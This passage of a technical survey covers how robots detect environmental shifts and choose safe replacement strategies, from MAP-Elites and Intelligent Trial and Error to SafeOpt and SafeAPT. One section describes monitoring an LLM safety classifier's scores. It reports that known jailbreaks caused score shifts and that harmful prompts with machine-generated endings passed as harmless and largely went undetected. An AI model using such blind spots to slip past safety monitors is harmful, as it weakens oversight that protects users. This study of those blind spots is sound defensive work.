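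On a real robot pushing a chair, the combined monitor, Sentinel, caught all 10 failed runs and raised one false alarm in 10 successful ones. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The threshold came from only 10 earlier runs, and the lowest false-alarm rate that 10 runs can guarantee, even with the threshold set at their highest sum, is 1 in 11. Alarms came after 9.6 seconds on average, and Agia describes the system as detecting failures as they happen rather than predicting them. A robot that can fall within a second or two would need something faster.

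### Monitoring a safety classifier's scores

Leong's monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. The main experiment had 800 cases, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each case had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased requests or known jailbreaks.

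The monitor passed in 86.8% of cases, raising an alarm only after the change and none on a matching unchanged stream. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 cases, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. Between 2% and 9.5% of unchanged streams caused an alarm, depending on the classifier. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but it varied greatly with the classifier and the type of change. The monitor detected jailbreaks after about 24 prompts with one classifier, and mixed-language text after about 94 with another.

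This test was fairly easy because the earlier prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful. It measured whether the monitor detected a change in scores, not whether the classifier had become less accurate. Leong also found that mixing code, creative writing and long conversations into the harmless traffic raised one classifier's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

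CUSUM looked better than the window test at catching a small, persistent change. In a simulation where only 4% of prompts had shifted, CUSUM raised an alarm after about 930 prompts, whereas the window test detected the change reliably only when 20% had shifted. But CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run on mixed traffic and hardly changed in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results. Sequential tests are also not always worth the added complexity. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found a simple calibrated threshold competitive with them for monitoring language-model outputs on mathematical reasoning and deliberate attacks.

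### Shifts that leave the readings normal

A monitor can silently miss a shift that does not affect what it tracks. If its readings have the same distribution before and after the change, D in the delay formula is 0 and the predicted delay is infinite. Any alarm after the change is then a false alarm whose timing is coincidental.

Leong tested something close to this with 22 harmful prompts that one classifier had rated safe because of their machine-generated endings. Their scores resembled those of harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of prompts was probably part of the reason, since the monitor caught the change in only 14 of 40 runs even with a classifier that rated most of them harmful. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* describes a similar problem in predicting how traffic will move, where forecasts after a shift can look plausible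 but be wrong, with no rise in the model's reported uncertainty.

Tracking several quantities helps because one can reveal a change that another misses. Clear ice, for example, looks normal to a robot's camera and still makes its feet slide. But false alarms add up across monitors. Four monitors, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, could together produce a false alarm every 25 seconds.

### Why an alarm does not identify the remedy

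A robot can infer from high prediction error that something has changed, but the cause could be ice, a sliding parcel or a weak motor, and these call for different responses. Crouching might help with a sliding parcel but would be a poor choice with a weak motor.

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, measured the gap between detecting a change and adapting to it, using a simulated walker controlled from camera images. A detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar conditions caught more than 95% of cases in which the walker's torso had become heavier, including weights not used in calibration. But eight methods for telling known weight changes from new ones did little better than chance. Specialist corrections for known changes raised the walker's return only from about 26 to between 32 and 35, compared with 935 for the same controller in a low-friction test that it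 could already handle. Zhao explains that distance from the training data does not specify which action to change, in which direction or by how much.

### Missed alarms and needless adaptation

Yang's experiments show that an agent can lose points both by failing to adapt to a large shift and by adapting to a small one. After an alarm, the agent deletes most of its stored experience so that its world model relearns from recent data. When gravity doubled, this earned about 203 more points per episode in the later part of the test than training on everything. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept its old data recovered by itself to about 900 points, while the one that deleted it levelled off at about 716. The two losses were therefore similar in size. Needless adaptation can cause a larger loss. When Zhao applied a single learned correction everywhere, the walker lost 410 points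 in familiar conditions.

The right threshold therefore depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a harmful shift has happened, M the cost of missing it and N the cost of adapting needlessly. If the response works, adapting is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)N, or

p > N / (M + N).

If a fall is 50 times as bad as a late delivery, the robot should switch to short steps once the chance of ice passes about 2%. If the response is a crouch that could do half as much damage as a fall, the robot should wait until the chance passes one in three. The same monitor should therefore have a lower threshold for low-harm, reversible responses than for risky trials. Slowing down early also gives the robot time to collect more readings before it has to choose a strategy.

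## Preparing candidate strategies and choosing among them by trial

A robot that has detected ice needs another gait to try. It would fall too many times learning one from scratch, so developers usually prepare a repertoire, or stored collection, of candidate gaits in simulation, and the robot only has to choose among them.

### Filling a repertoire with MAP-Elites

Ordinary training keeps only the policy that scored best. If the robot later loses the firm grip or breaks the leg that this policy depends on, it has no other policy to try. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts policies into many kinds and keeps the best of each.

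The designers first choose a few numbers that describe behaviour and divide their ranges into cells. For a six-legged robot, the team used the share of time that each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Six legs with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. One cell holds gaits in which all six legs share the work equally, and another holds gaits in which the middle left leg never touches the ground. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joints' swings. The algorithm then works as follows:

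1. Generate 400 random gaits, run each for five seconds in a simulator, and place it in the cell that matches its leg contacts.
2. Pick a stored gait at random and copy it, giving each of its 36 numbers a 5% chance of changing to a random value.
3. Run the altered copy in the simulator and record its leg contacts and the distance it covers.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
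5. Return to step 2 until the simulator has run 40 million gaits.

An altered copy often belongs in a different cell from its parent. This makes the method faster than a separate search for each kind of gait, because a good gait that barely uses one leg is a useful starting point for one that does not use it at all. After 20 million simulated runs, MAP-Elites filled about 83% of the cells, with gaits that averaged 0.22 m/s. The same number of random gaits filled 55% of the cells and averaged 0.06 m/s.

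Building one repertoire took 40 million runs and two weeks on a 16-core computer, but developers need to do this only once for each robot design. Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* that the same runs would take 6.3 years on a real robot. Newer variants such as CMA-ME fill the cells faster by replacing random changes with a more efficient search, according to *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025).

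For the delivery robot, the numbers describing each gait might be step length and body height. One cell would then hold the fastest upright gait with short steps, and another would hold the fastest gait in a deep crouch.

### Intelligent Trial and Error

The finished repertoire held about 13,000 gaits. At eight seconds a trial, a damaged robot would need about 29 hours to try them all. Cully and colleagues cut the search to about a minute with a second algorithm, Intelligent Trial and Error. Each trial also updates the predictions for similar, untried gaits.

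The predictions come from a Gaussian process. For every gait in the repertoire, this model gives an expected speed μ and an uncertainty σ. It begins with the speeds from the simulator, which describe an undamaged robot on flat ground, and learns how wrong they are. Suppose the robot has tried one gait, a, and measured speed y. Leaving out a small allowance for measurement noise, the prediction for any other gait x becomes

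μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, a) × (y − P(a)), with σ(x)² = 1 − k(x, a)²,

where P is the speed in the simulator and k(x, a) is the similarity of the two gaits. Similarity is 1 for identical gaits and falls towards 0 as they become more different. With the published settings, it is about 0.75 for two gaits in which one leg's time on the ground differs by a quarter, and about 0.06 if one leg goes from always on the ground to never. After several trials, the formula becomes

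μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(y − P(a)), with σ(x)² = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here k lists the similarity of x to each tested gait, K lists the similarities among the tested gaits, and the bracket lists the errors found so far. The factor K⁻¹ prevents two nearly identical trials from counting as independent evidence.

For example, suppose the simulator predicts 0.32 m/s for gait A, but the damaged robot walks at only 0.04 m/s, an error of −0.28. Gait B is one cell away from A, so its predicted speed drops by 0.75 × 0.28, from 0.31 to 0.10 m/s. Gait C does not use the leg that A relies on, so its predicted speed drops only from 0.27 to 0.25 m/s. One bad trial has therefore ruled out a family of gaits, even though the robot has not identified the broken leg.

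The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + κσ(x). The second term rewards uncertainty to encourage exploration. The team set κ to only 0.05 because most of the exploration had already happened in simulation. Gait C scores about 0.30 and B about 0.13, so the robot tries C, measures its speed, updates every prediction and chooses again. Using a statistical model to choose each test, so that few are needed, is known as Bayesian optimization.

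The search stops when the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the highest speed the model predicts for any gait. If C reaches 0.24 m/s and the highest prediction is 0.26 m/s, the robot keeps C because the model predicts little further gain. The search also stops after 20 trials, a limit that only 2 of 240 runs on the real robot reached.

Those 240 runs covered six conditions, with 40 in each. The table compares the median speed after adaptation with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

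| Condition of the robot | Standard gait | Gait found by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds, and 90% of searches took between 3 and 16 trials. These results are strong evidence by the field's standards because they come from many runs on hardware with eight separately built repertoires.

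The repertoire accounts for most of the method's performance. In a simulated comparison with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 m/s after 17 trials. Trying 17 stored gaits at random and keeping the best reached 0.21 m/s. Bayesian optimization that searched the 36 numbers directly, without the repertoire, reached only 0.04 m/s.

The evidence for changes in the surroundings is weaker because it comes only from simulation. On slopes of up to 10 degrees, robots with a missing leg still found gaits faster than 0.2 m/s in fewer than 15 trials, using the repertoire built on flat ground. On steeper slopes, the searches took longer and the gaits were worse.

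### SMERL: a few policies that differ

MAP-Elites requires designers to decide in advance which features of behaviour should vary. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning (SMERL), which avoids that decision. SMERL trains a small set of neural-network policies in a single environment and rewards them for behaving differently from one another.

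The ideal set would solve a max-min problem:

max over sets Π of [ min over environments M′ of ( max over policies π in Π of R(π, M′) ) ],

where R(π, M′) is the return of policy π in environment M′. The innermost part assumes that in any given environment the agent uses the best policy in its set. The minimum finds the environment in which even that policy does worst, and the outer maximum finds the set for which this worst case is as good as possible. A set can do well on this measure even if every policy in it fails somewhere, as long as they fail in different places.

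Developers cannot solve this directly, because they do not know which environments the agent will meet. SMERL therefore makes the policies as distinct as possible while keeping each one nearly as good as the best known policy in training. Every policy has a label z, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the state the agent is in. The reward at each step is

r + α × [1 if R(π) ≥ R\* − ε, otherwise 0] × (log q(z | s) − log p(z)).

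Here r is the ordinary reward for the task, R\* is the best return a standard agent achieved in training, ε is the drop in return developers will accept, and α sets the weight of the diversity bonus. The discriminator assigns the correct label a probability of q(z | s), and p(z) is the probability of guessing that label by chance. With five policies, p(z) is 0.2. If the discriminator assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, the last bracket is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5. If it assigns only 0.2, the same as chance, the bracket is zero.

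SMERL gives a diversity bonus only to policies that do the task, because useless behaviour can be very distinctive. A robot lying on its back, for example, is easy to recognize but does not do the task. DIAYN, a comparison method that rewards diversity alone, only occasionally produced a policy that solved the task.

After release, the agent has a budget of K trials. It runs each of K policies for one episode and keeps the policy with the highest return. If returns are noisy, one episode per policy is little evidence, since a mediocre policy may get a high return by luck.

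The theory behind SMERL applies to a new environment M′ if the best policy for M′ earns a return within ε of the best possible in the training environment and produces the same distribution of movements in both environments. A blocked path is the ideal case, because the detour is only slightly longer than the usual route and an agent taking it moves the same way whether or not the obstacle is there.

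The example of a robot walking on ice fits the proofs' assumptions less well. Taking short steps would have to reduce the robot's reward on dry ground by less than ε, and its feet would have to grip the ice well enough for it to move just as it did in training. The proofs also assume discrete states and actions and a sufficiently large set of policies.

Kumar and colleagues tested sets of five policies on three simulated robots under obstacles, sudden forces on a joint and motor failures. SMERL was consistently at least as robust as both a single standard policy and five policies trained without the diversity bonus. It did not beat every alternative, and adding the diversity bonus at all times worked comparatively well when the two-legged walker's motors failed. The experiments used three training runs per method.

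### Bayesian Policy Reuse

SMERL treats the candidates as unrelated when choosing among them, so the result of one trial doesn't change its estimates for the others. But if a robot slips while walking normally, it has learned something about the ground, which should also change its estimate for the crouch. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a way to use such information.

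Before release, the developers run every policy in every known kind of condition. They record how well each policy performs and what signals the robot receives, such as slips, rewards or changes of state. After release, the robot holds a belief, which is a probability for each kind of condition. When policy π produces signal σ, the robot multiplies its belief in each condition by the probability of that signal in that condition, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

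new belief in τ = P(σ | τ, π) × old belief in τ ÷ (the sum of these products over all conditions).

Suppose the delivery robot believes that the ground is probably dry, and then slips while walking normally.

| Condition | Belief before | Probability of a slip | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Icy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Heavily loaded | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

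The products add up to 0.30, so the robot divides each by 0.30. A single slip has made ice the most likely condition.

The robot can now compare its policies. Suppose normal walking earns 10 points on dry ground, 0 on ice and 6 under a heavy load, while short steps earn 6, 7 and 4 in the same conditions. Before the slip, the expected returns were 6.6 for normal walking and 6.1 for short steps. After the slip, they are 2.6 and 6.5. The robot switches to short steps because it slipped while walking normally, without having tried short steps.

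Always choosing the policy with the highest expected return can leave the robot with a wrong belief, because a cautious policy may reveal little. If short steps rarely cause a slip on any surface, the robot learns almost nothing about the ground from a successful run, whereas a second slip during normal walking would raise its belief in ice to about 0.91. Rosman and colleagues therefore tested several selection rules that also consider how much the robot could learn from a trial.

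In one simulation, a base station had to find poachers in a wildlife reserve by sending a drone to one of 68 locations on each flight, with one prepared policy per location. Three of the rules for choosing which policy to try settled on an answer after about 15 flights, roughly a quarter of the 68 needed to try every policy. A fourth, based on expected improvement, was faster. Two others failed to settle within 50 flights.

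Bayesian Policy Reuse was faster than a standard method that updated only one policy's estimate after each flight. The comparison slightly overstates its advantage, however, because that advantage depends on extensive work beforehand. With 68 policies and 68 possible locations, the developers have to model 4,624 combinations.

The new condition does not have to match a known one exactly. In a simpler example, a simulated golfing robot with four clubs had experience of holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards, then faced a 179-yard hole whose distance it could not measure. Its first shot, with the longest club, went about 35 yards too far. That result made the 170-yard hole the closest match, and the robot used the right club from the second shot onwards.

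Most versions of the method use an episode's total return as the signal, so the robot learns nothing until the episode ends. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses each change of state, together with the action and reward. A robot on ice could then update its belief after a few steps and switch policies before the delivery is over. The method fits a model of the dynamics for each known condition from a few samples, and it can add new conditions and policies after release.

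### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The early methods built their repertoires in simulation, so the stored gaits could depend on the simulator's errors. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, a method that avoids this by learning the repertoire on the robot itself. URSA collected five hours of data on a four-legged Unitree A1 and used a learned world model for additional practice. It stored 4,096 varied skills and could learn on its own which features of behaviour should vary. The developers defined a set of safe states, mainly upright postures, and a training constraint discouraged skills that took the robot out of those states.

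The team then disabled joints or whole legs and searched the skills with Intelligent Trial and Error. URSA outperformed both comparison methods in three of five damage cases on the real robot, but each result came from only two runs. In simulation, it did best in five of nine cases. When whole legs failed, another method that kept eight nearly optimal skills did better, so greater diversity does not always help.

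In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) prepare policies that differ in caution. They measure caution with conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. With α at 0.25, for example, training maximizes the average return over all runs but requires the average over the worst quarter to stay above a set level. A small α produces a policy that protects against rare bad runs but may be slow on easy ground.

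After release, the agent runs each policy once, then repeatedly chooses the one with the highest sum of average return and an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks the more that policy is run. On a Unitree Go2 robot in unfamiliar terrain, this method selected the best policy within two minutes. In simulation, the risk-aware policies had nearly twice the average and worst-case performance of a standard baseline under disturbances. However, the selection rule measures performance only by average return, so the robot will settle on a risky policy over a cautious one if the risky policy's average is slightly higher.

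A delivery robot also needs to turn, stop and steer, and damage may affect each skill differently. The method APROL prepares separate repertoires for different conditions, such as a lost leg or low friction, and chooses the one that best matches what the robot observes. Allard and colleagues instead build skills in layers, from single-leg movements to whole-body walking, so that the robot has several ways to perform each skill. In a real maze, a six-legged robot with a missing leg needed 43% fewer actions with their method than with the best earlier one in the hardest scenarios.

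A gait can also do well once and then fail when the robot repeats it. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) therefore predicts how each candidate will behave over repeated runs and revises the prediction during recovery. It penalizes uncertain candidates and extends a trial only if the robot's performance stays above a threshold. It claims no formal safety guarantee.

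*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) presents a method for robots whose conditions keep changing. The method builds an archive of policies while the environment changes and sorts them by the physics that the agent detects. The paper also describes TeLAPA, which keeps a varied archive for every past task and uses short trials to pick a starting point when a new task begins. Tests of TeLAPA included simulated surfaces whose friction rose and fell, but the agent was told when each task changed, whereas a deployed robot would have to detect the change itself.

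Some researchers search for a new strategy after the robot is damaged instead of preparing a repertoire. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) adds the damage to a fast simulation of the robot and searches there for a new gait. It reports successful tests on a six-legged robot that had lost one or two legs. The search isn't limited to stored gaits, but it requires an accurate description of the damage.

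*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a harder benchmark, in which soft robots with unfamiliar bodies get nine complete trials and no stored repertoire. The first three trials test changes of fixed sizes, and a statistical model chooses the other six. The benchmark helps show how much a repertoire adds, since a method that has one should at least beat a method that starts without one.

### When no stored strategy works

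Allard and colleagues state the assumption that repertoire methods share: some of the stored solutions must still work in the real world. In symbols, a repertoire Π covers an environment M′ if

max over policies π in Π of R(π, M′) ≥ R_min,

where R_min is the lowest acceptable return. Coverage in this sense is different from the share of cells that MAP-Elites fills. A repertoire with 83% of its cells full contains many ways to walk on the simulator's flat ground, but all of them might fail on ice.

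*AutoQD* (2025) measures something close to coverage. It changes a simulated robot's mass and counts how many stored policies still earn at least 90%, or 70%, of the best return in the original environment. It argues that it is acceptable for most policies to fail as long as some still do well. That is enough for coverage, but the robot also has to find a policy that works. If 1% of the policies work and the robot tries 20 at random, it has an 18% chance of finding one that does. When so few policies work, the model that guides the search matters as much as the size of the repertoire.

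Intelligent Trial and Error sometimes failed on a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Cully and colleagues tried 14 kinds of damage, with 15 runs each. The arm got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. In those two cases, the postures that would have worked were too different from any in the repertoire, because the designers had described behaviour only by the gripper's final position and each cell kept a single posture for reaching that position.

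SMERL's results show that coverage disappears as the shift grows. The table gives the returns of five policies on a simulated running robot when a force hits one joint. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better.

| Force | Best of the five | Average of the five | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −91 | −133 |
| 100 | −84 | −92 | −108 |
| 300 | −223 | −528 | −1,239 |
| 500 | −284 | −709 | −1,196 |
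| 700 | −770 | −1,088 | −1,759 |
| 900 | −1,238 | −1,292 | −1,425 |

Choosing the right policy makes a large difference at a force of 500, but at 900 every policy does very badly, and the best is only about 4% better than the average. Training scores do not predict which policy will do well after a shift. The policy that did best with no force came second to last at a force of 300.

None of the three original selection methods reliably detects this situation. SMERL returns the best of its policies even if that policy scores poorly. Intelligent Trial and Error decides when to stop by comparing the best measured speed with the model's predictions, which fall as trials go badly, so the robot can stop with a gait that is only the best of several poor ones. Rosman and colleagues define regret as the shortfall from the best policy in the library, so an agent that picks the least bad of several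 useless policies has zero regret.

A robot can avoid this mistake by checking the result against a fixed minimum such as R_min. If no candidate reaches that minimum within the allowed trials, the robot should stop or ask for help.

Bayesian Policy Reuse can also assign a high probability to the wrong condition. Suppose the robot slips because of a weak motor, which is not one of its three known conditions. The probabilities of the dry, icy and loaded conditions must still add up to 1, so the probability of ice may rise close to 1. Liu and colleagues warn that reusing a fixed library on an unknown task can cause negative transfer, in which old experience makes performance worse.

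The sum of the products in the update may serve as a warning sign. In the worked example, it was 0.30, the probability of a slip under the robot's beliefs before the update. If the robot keeps observing things that were very unlikely under its beliefs, perhaps none of its known conditions fits.

### When the trials are the danger

A repertoire can contain an excellent strategy and still be unsafe to search. Suppose the delivery robot is on an icy slope above a road, with five candidates whose chances of a fall are 2%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 60%. If the robot tries each one once, and the outcomes are independent, it has an 82% chance of falling at least once. SMERL's choice rule and the first stage of Zeng and Dixit's rule both require the agent to run every policy once. In SMERL's test with a force of 300, the average return was −528 during the trials, while the policy they identified had a return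 of −223.

Intelligent Trial and Error skips most of the repertoire, but a damaged robot still typically made about eight trials, in a laboratory where people could pick it up. Some damage could make the robot flip over, which caused the camera system to report impossible distances. Cully and colleagues set those readings to zero, so a fall scored the same as standing still, although falling is usually far more dangerous on a pavement. They also compared search methods in simulation, partly because doing so on hardware would have repeatedly worn out or broken the robot.

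A more varied repertoire is more likely to contain a strategy that works after a large shift, but many of its other strategies will fail badly, so trying one arbitrarily is riskier. The uncertainty bonus increases the risk because it favours the candidates the robot knows least about.

Developers can reduce the danger by basing the choice on harm as well as speed. In the Bayesian example, normal walking on ice earned 0 points. If the developers score it at −20 to reflect the damage from a fall, its expected return before the first slip drops from 6.6 to 0.6. The robot then starts with short steps, because a 30% chance of ice is enough to rule out normal walking. This works only if the developers estimate the harm correctly for each policy and condition.

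The robot can also screen candidates in simulation before trying them. When Cully and colleagues tested ordinary Bayesian optimization on the damaged arm, they first simulated each proposed posture with the damage included and rejected any in which the arm would hit itself. A robot that knows only that something has changed cannot simulate the new conditions as precisely, but it could simulate several plausible changes and reject candidates that fail under them.

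Keeping a familiar option available also helps. *Nine Trials to Recover* keeps the damaged robot's original gait as a fallback in case none of the new ones is better. On ice, the original gait may be the most dangerous candidate, so the delivery robot would need a different fallback, such as lowering itself to the ground. A stricter approach allows only trials that are likely to stay above the safety limit.

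## Keeping every trial within a safety limit

Before each trial, a robot on ice needs some reason to expect that it will not fall. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a 2026 review, calls the search constrained Bayesian optimization if only the final strategy has to meet the limit, and safe Bayesian optimization if every trial does. Some methods are in between, allowing a fixed number of failures.

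### SafeOpt: widening a known safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the basis for most later work on safe Bayesian optimization. SafeOpt starts from a *seed set* of one or more strategies that the developers already know to be safe, and works outwards from there. The original version used a single score for both performance and safety, but the method extends to separate safety scores.

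SafeOpt assumes that similar strategies have similar scores. A new strategy x′ joins the safe set if some strategy x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here ℓ(x), the lower confidence bound on the score of x, is the predicted score minus a multiple of its uncertainty. The distance d(x, x′) measures how different the two strategies are, and h is the safety limit. The Lipschitz constant L is the most the score can change per unit of distance.

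The delivery robot's safety score could be its *tilt margin*, which is how many more degrees it could have leaned without toppling at the worst moment of the trial. Suppose the limit is 10 degrees, the lower bound for 10 cm steps is 30 degrees, and the margin changes by at most 4 degrees per centimetre of step length. Steps of up to 15 cm are then safe, because 30 − 4 × 5 = 10. If trials at 15 cm raise the lower bound there to 18 degrees, the safe set expands to include steps of up to 17 cm.

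SafeOpt tries only strategies in the safe set, and it chooses them from two groups. Potential maximizers are strategies that might be the best safe one. Potential expanders are strategies that might bring new ones into the set if they score well. SafeOpt tries the strategy in either group with the most uncertain score.

Expanders matter because a search that looks only for high rewards can get stuck. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a variant that used the same safe set but always tried the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value. The variant sometimes skipped low-scoring candidates at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

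SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the series meets the safety limit and the search eventually finds a strategy close to the best one it can reach. This requires a safe seed, a correct L, bounded measurement noise and a known bound on how large and jagged the score function can be.

The original tests of SafeOpt used recorded film ratings and measurements from rats with spinal injuries, for which a bad pattern of electrical stimulation can be painful. SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe option in either test. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, also from 2015, built on SafeOpt to tune the controllers of small drones, starting from a controller known to be safe.

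### Safety-aware Intelligent Trial and Error

A damaged robot may not have a strategy that anyone knows to be safe. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, gave this as a drawback of SafeOpt and extended Intelligent Trial and Error instead. They added a safety measure to the features that define the repertoire's cells, and a second Gaussian process to predict that measure on the damaged robot. The robot tries the candidate with the highest value of

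expected improvement × probability of meeting the limit.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

In the test, a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot that costs about €250,000, had to crawl with locked or bent joints. The safety limit applied to the total contact force on its body. The team compared three methods in four damage conditions, with 30 trials per run. Ordinary Intelligent Trial and Error broke the limit in about 29 of the 30 trials in the median run. A version that treated speed and force as two separate goals broke it in more than 22. The safety-aware version broke it in fewer than 10 trials in three conditions and in 14 in the fourth.

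That is a large improvement, but it is still far too many violations for a robot on a pavement. One reason is that the rule lowers the scores of dangerous candidates without excluding them. Suppose one gait has an expected improvement of 5 cm/s and a 40% chance of being safe, and another has an expected improvement of 1 cm/s and a 95% chance. The first scores 2.0 and the second 0.95, so the robot tries the gait that will probably break the limit.

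### SafeAPT: a repertoire scored by its worst condition

*SafeAPT* (Safety-Aware Policy Transfer; Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) replaced this discount with a cutoff and changed how the repertoire is built.

SafeAPT uses MAP-Elites to fill its repertoire with policies, which it sorts by outcome, such as where a struck puck comes to rest. It simulates each policy under several conditions, with different friction, masses or joint damage. The policy's average outcome determines its cell in the repertoire, and its safety score is the lowest it received in any condition. When two policies fall in the same cell, SafeAPT keeps the one with the higher safety score.

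For example, a gait with tilt margins of 35, 28 and 12 degrees on dry, wet and icy ground scores 12, its smallest margin. A gait with margins of 40, 30 and 8 degrees has a higher average but scores 8, so the first gait gets the cell.

Sorting by outcome also lets the robot reuse its repertoire for a new goal. If someone moves the target for the puck, the robot only has to recalculate the reward of each stored policy. The 2016 method requires rebuilding the repertoire for each new goal, which Kaushik and colleagues say typically takes several hours.

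On the real robot, one Gaussian process predicts reward and another predicts safety. Both start from the simulator's figures, as in Intelligent Trial and Error. A rule called Expected Safe Improvement then scores each candidate x:

ESI(x) = EI(x) if μ(x) − κσ(x) ≥ h, and 0 otherwise.

EI is the expected improvement in reward, μ and σ are the predicted safety score and its uncertainty, and κ is a multiplier that the developers choose. A candidate whose lower confidence bound is under the limit has an ESI of zero, however large its expected reward. The robot runs the candidate with the highest ESI, measures its reward and safety score, updates both models and repeats until it runs out of trials.

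### The bound on violations

The cutoff implies a limit on the chance of a violation. A candidate passes only if μ − κσ ≥ h, which rearranges to

(h − μ) / σ ≤ −κ.

The left side says how many standard deviations the limit is from the predicted score. If the true score follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(score < h) = Φ((h − μ) / σ) ≤ Φ(−κ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The bound is therefore about 16% per trial for κ = 1, 2.3% for κ = 2 and 0.13% for κ = 3.

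These figures apply to one trial. If 20 independent trials each carried the full 2.3% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be about 37%. Dividing a 5% limit equally among the 20 trials allows a risk of 0.25% per trial, which requires κ of about 2.8. The earlier allowance of 1 in 100,000 per trial requires κ of about 4.3. A calculation that far into the tail depends on the exact shape of the distribution, which a few trials cannot confirm.

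The uncertainty σ also has to include everything that can vary. In Kaushik and colleagues' formula, it covers uncertainty about a candidate's underlying score but not variation from run to run. If that variation is as large as σ, a candidate that only just passes with κ = 2 has a nearly 8% chance of scoring below the limit in a single run.

### A worked example: tilt margins on ice

Suppose the robot needs a tilt margin of at least 10 degrees and uses a multiplier of 2. Its safety model makes the following predictions:

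| Candidate | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Result | Chance of violation, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short steps | 30° | 8° | 30 − 16 = 14° | Passes | 0.6% |
| Normal walking | 25° | 10° | 25 − 20 = 5° | Fails | 6.7% |
| Crouching | 40° | 5° | 40 − 10 = 30° | Passes | About 1 in a billion |

Normal walking fails because its predicted margin, though well above 10 degrees, is too uncertain. The 2016 rule would have reduced normal walking's expected improvement by only 6.7%, so the robot might have chosen that gait for its speed.

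Short steps have a higher expected improvement than crouching, which is slow, so the robot tries them. It measures a margin of 34 degrees, 4 more than predicted. Suppose the model gives the margins of short steps and normal walking a correlation of 0.8, and the measurement has no noise. The new prediction for normal walking is

mean: 25 + 0.8 × (10 / 8) × (34 − 30) = 29°

standard deviation: 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6°

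lower bound: 29 − 2 × 6 = 17°.

Normal walking now passes, although the robot has not tried it on the ice. The lower bound rose by 12 degrees, 4 from the good result and 8 from the smaller uncertainty. Normal walking would have passed even after a slightly disappointing result, since it passes whenever short steps measure at least 27 degrees.

A trial of crouching might have revealed much less about normal walking, because the two gaits are less alike. Expected Safe Improvement does not account for how much a trial would reveal about other gaits. It has no equivalent of SafeOpt's expanders, so a robot using it may keep trying promising candidates without ever running the trial that would make a better one eligible.

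### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Kaushik and colleagues tested SafeAPT on three simulated tasks. In the first, a lander had to hover 100 metres above an asteroid of unknown gravity without dropping below 40 metres. In the second, an arm with links of unknown length had to reach a target while avoiding four unsafe regions. In the third, a robot arm had to hit a hockey puck towards a target on a surface of unknown friction while keeping the puck at least 10 cm from the table's edge.

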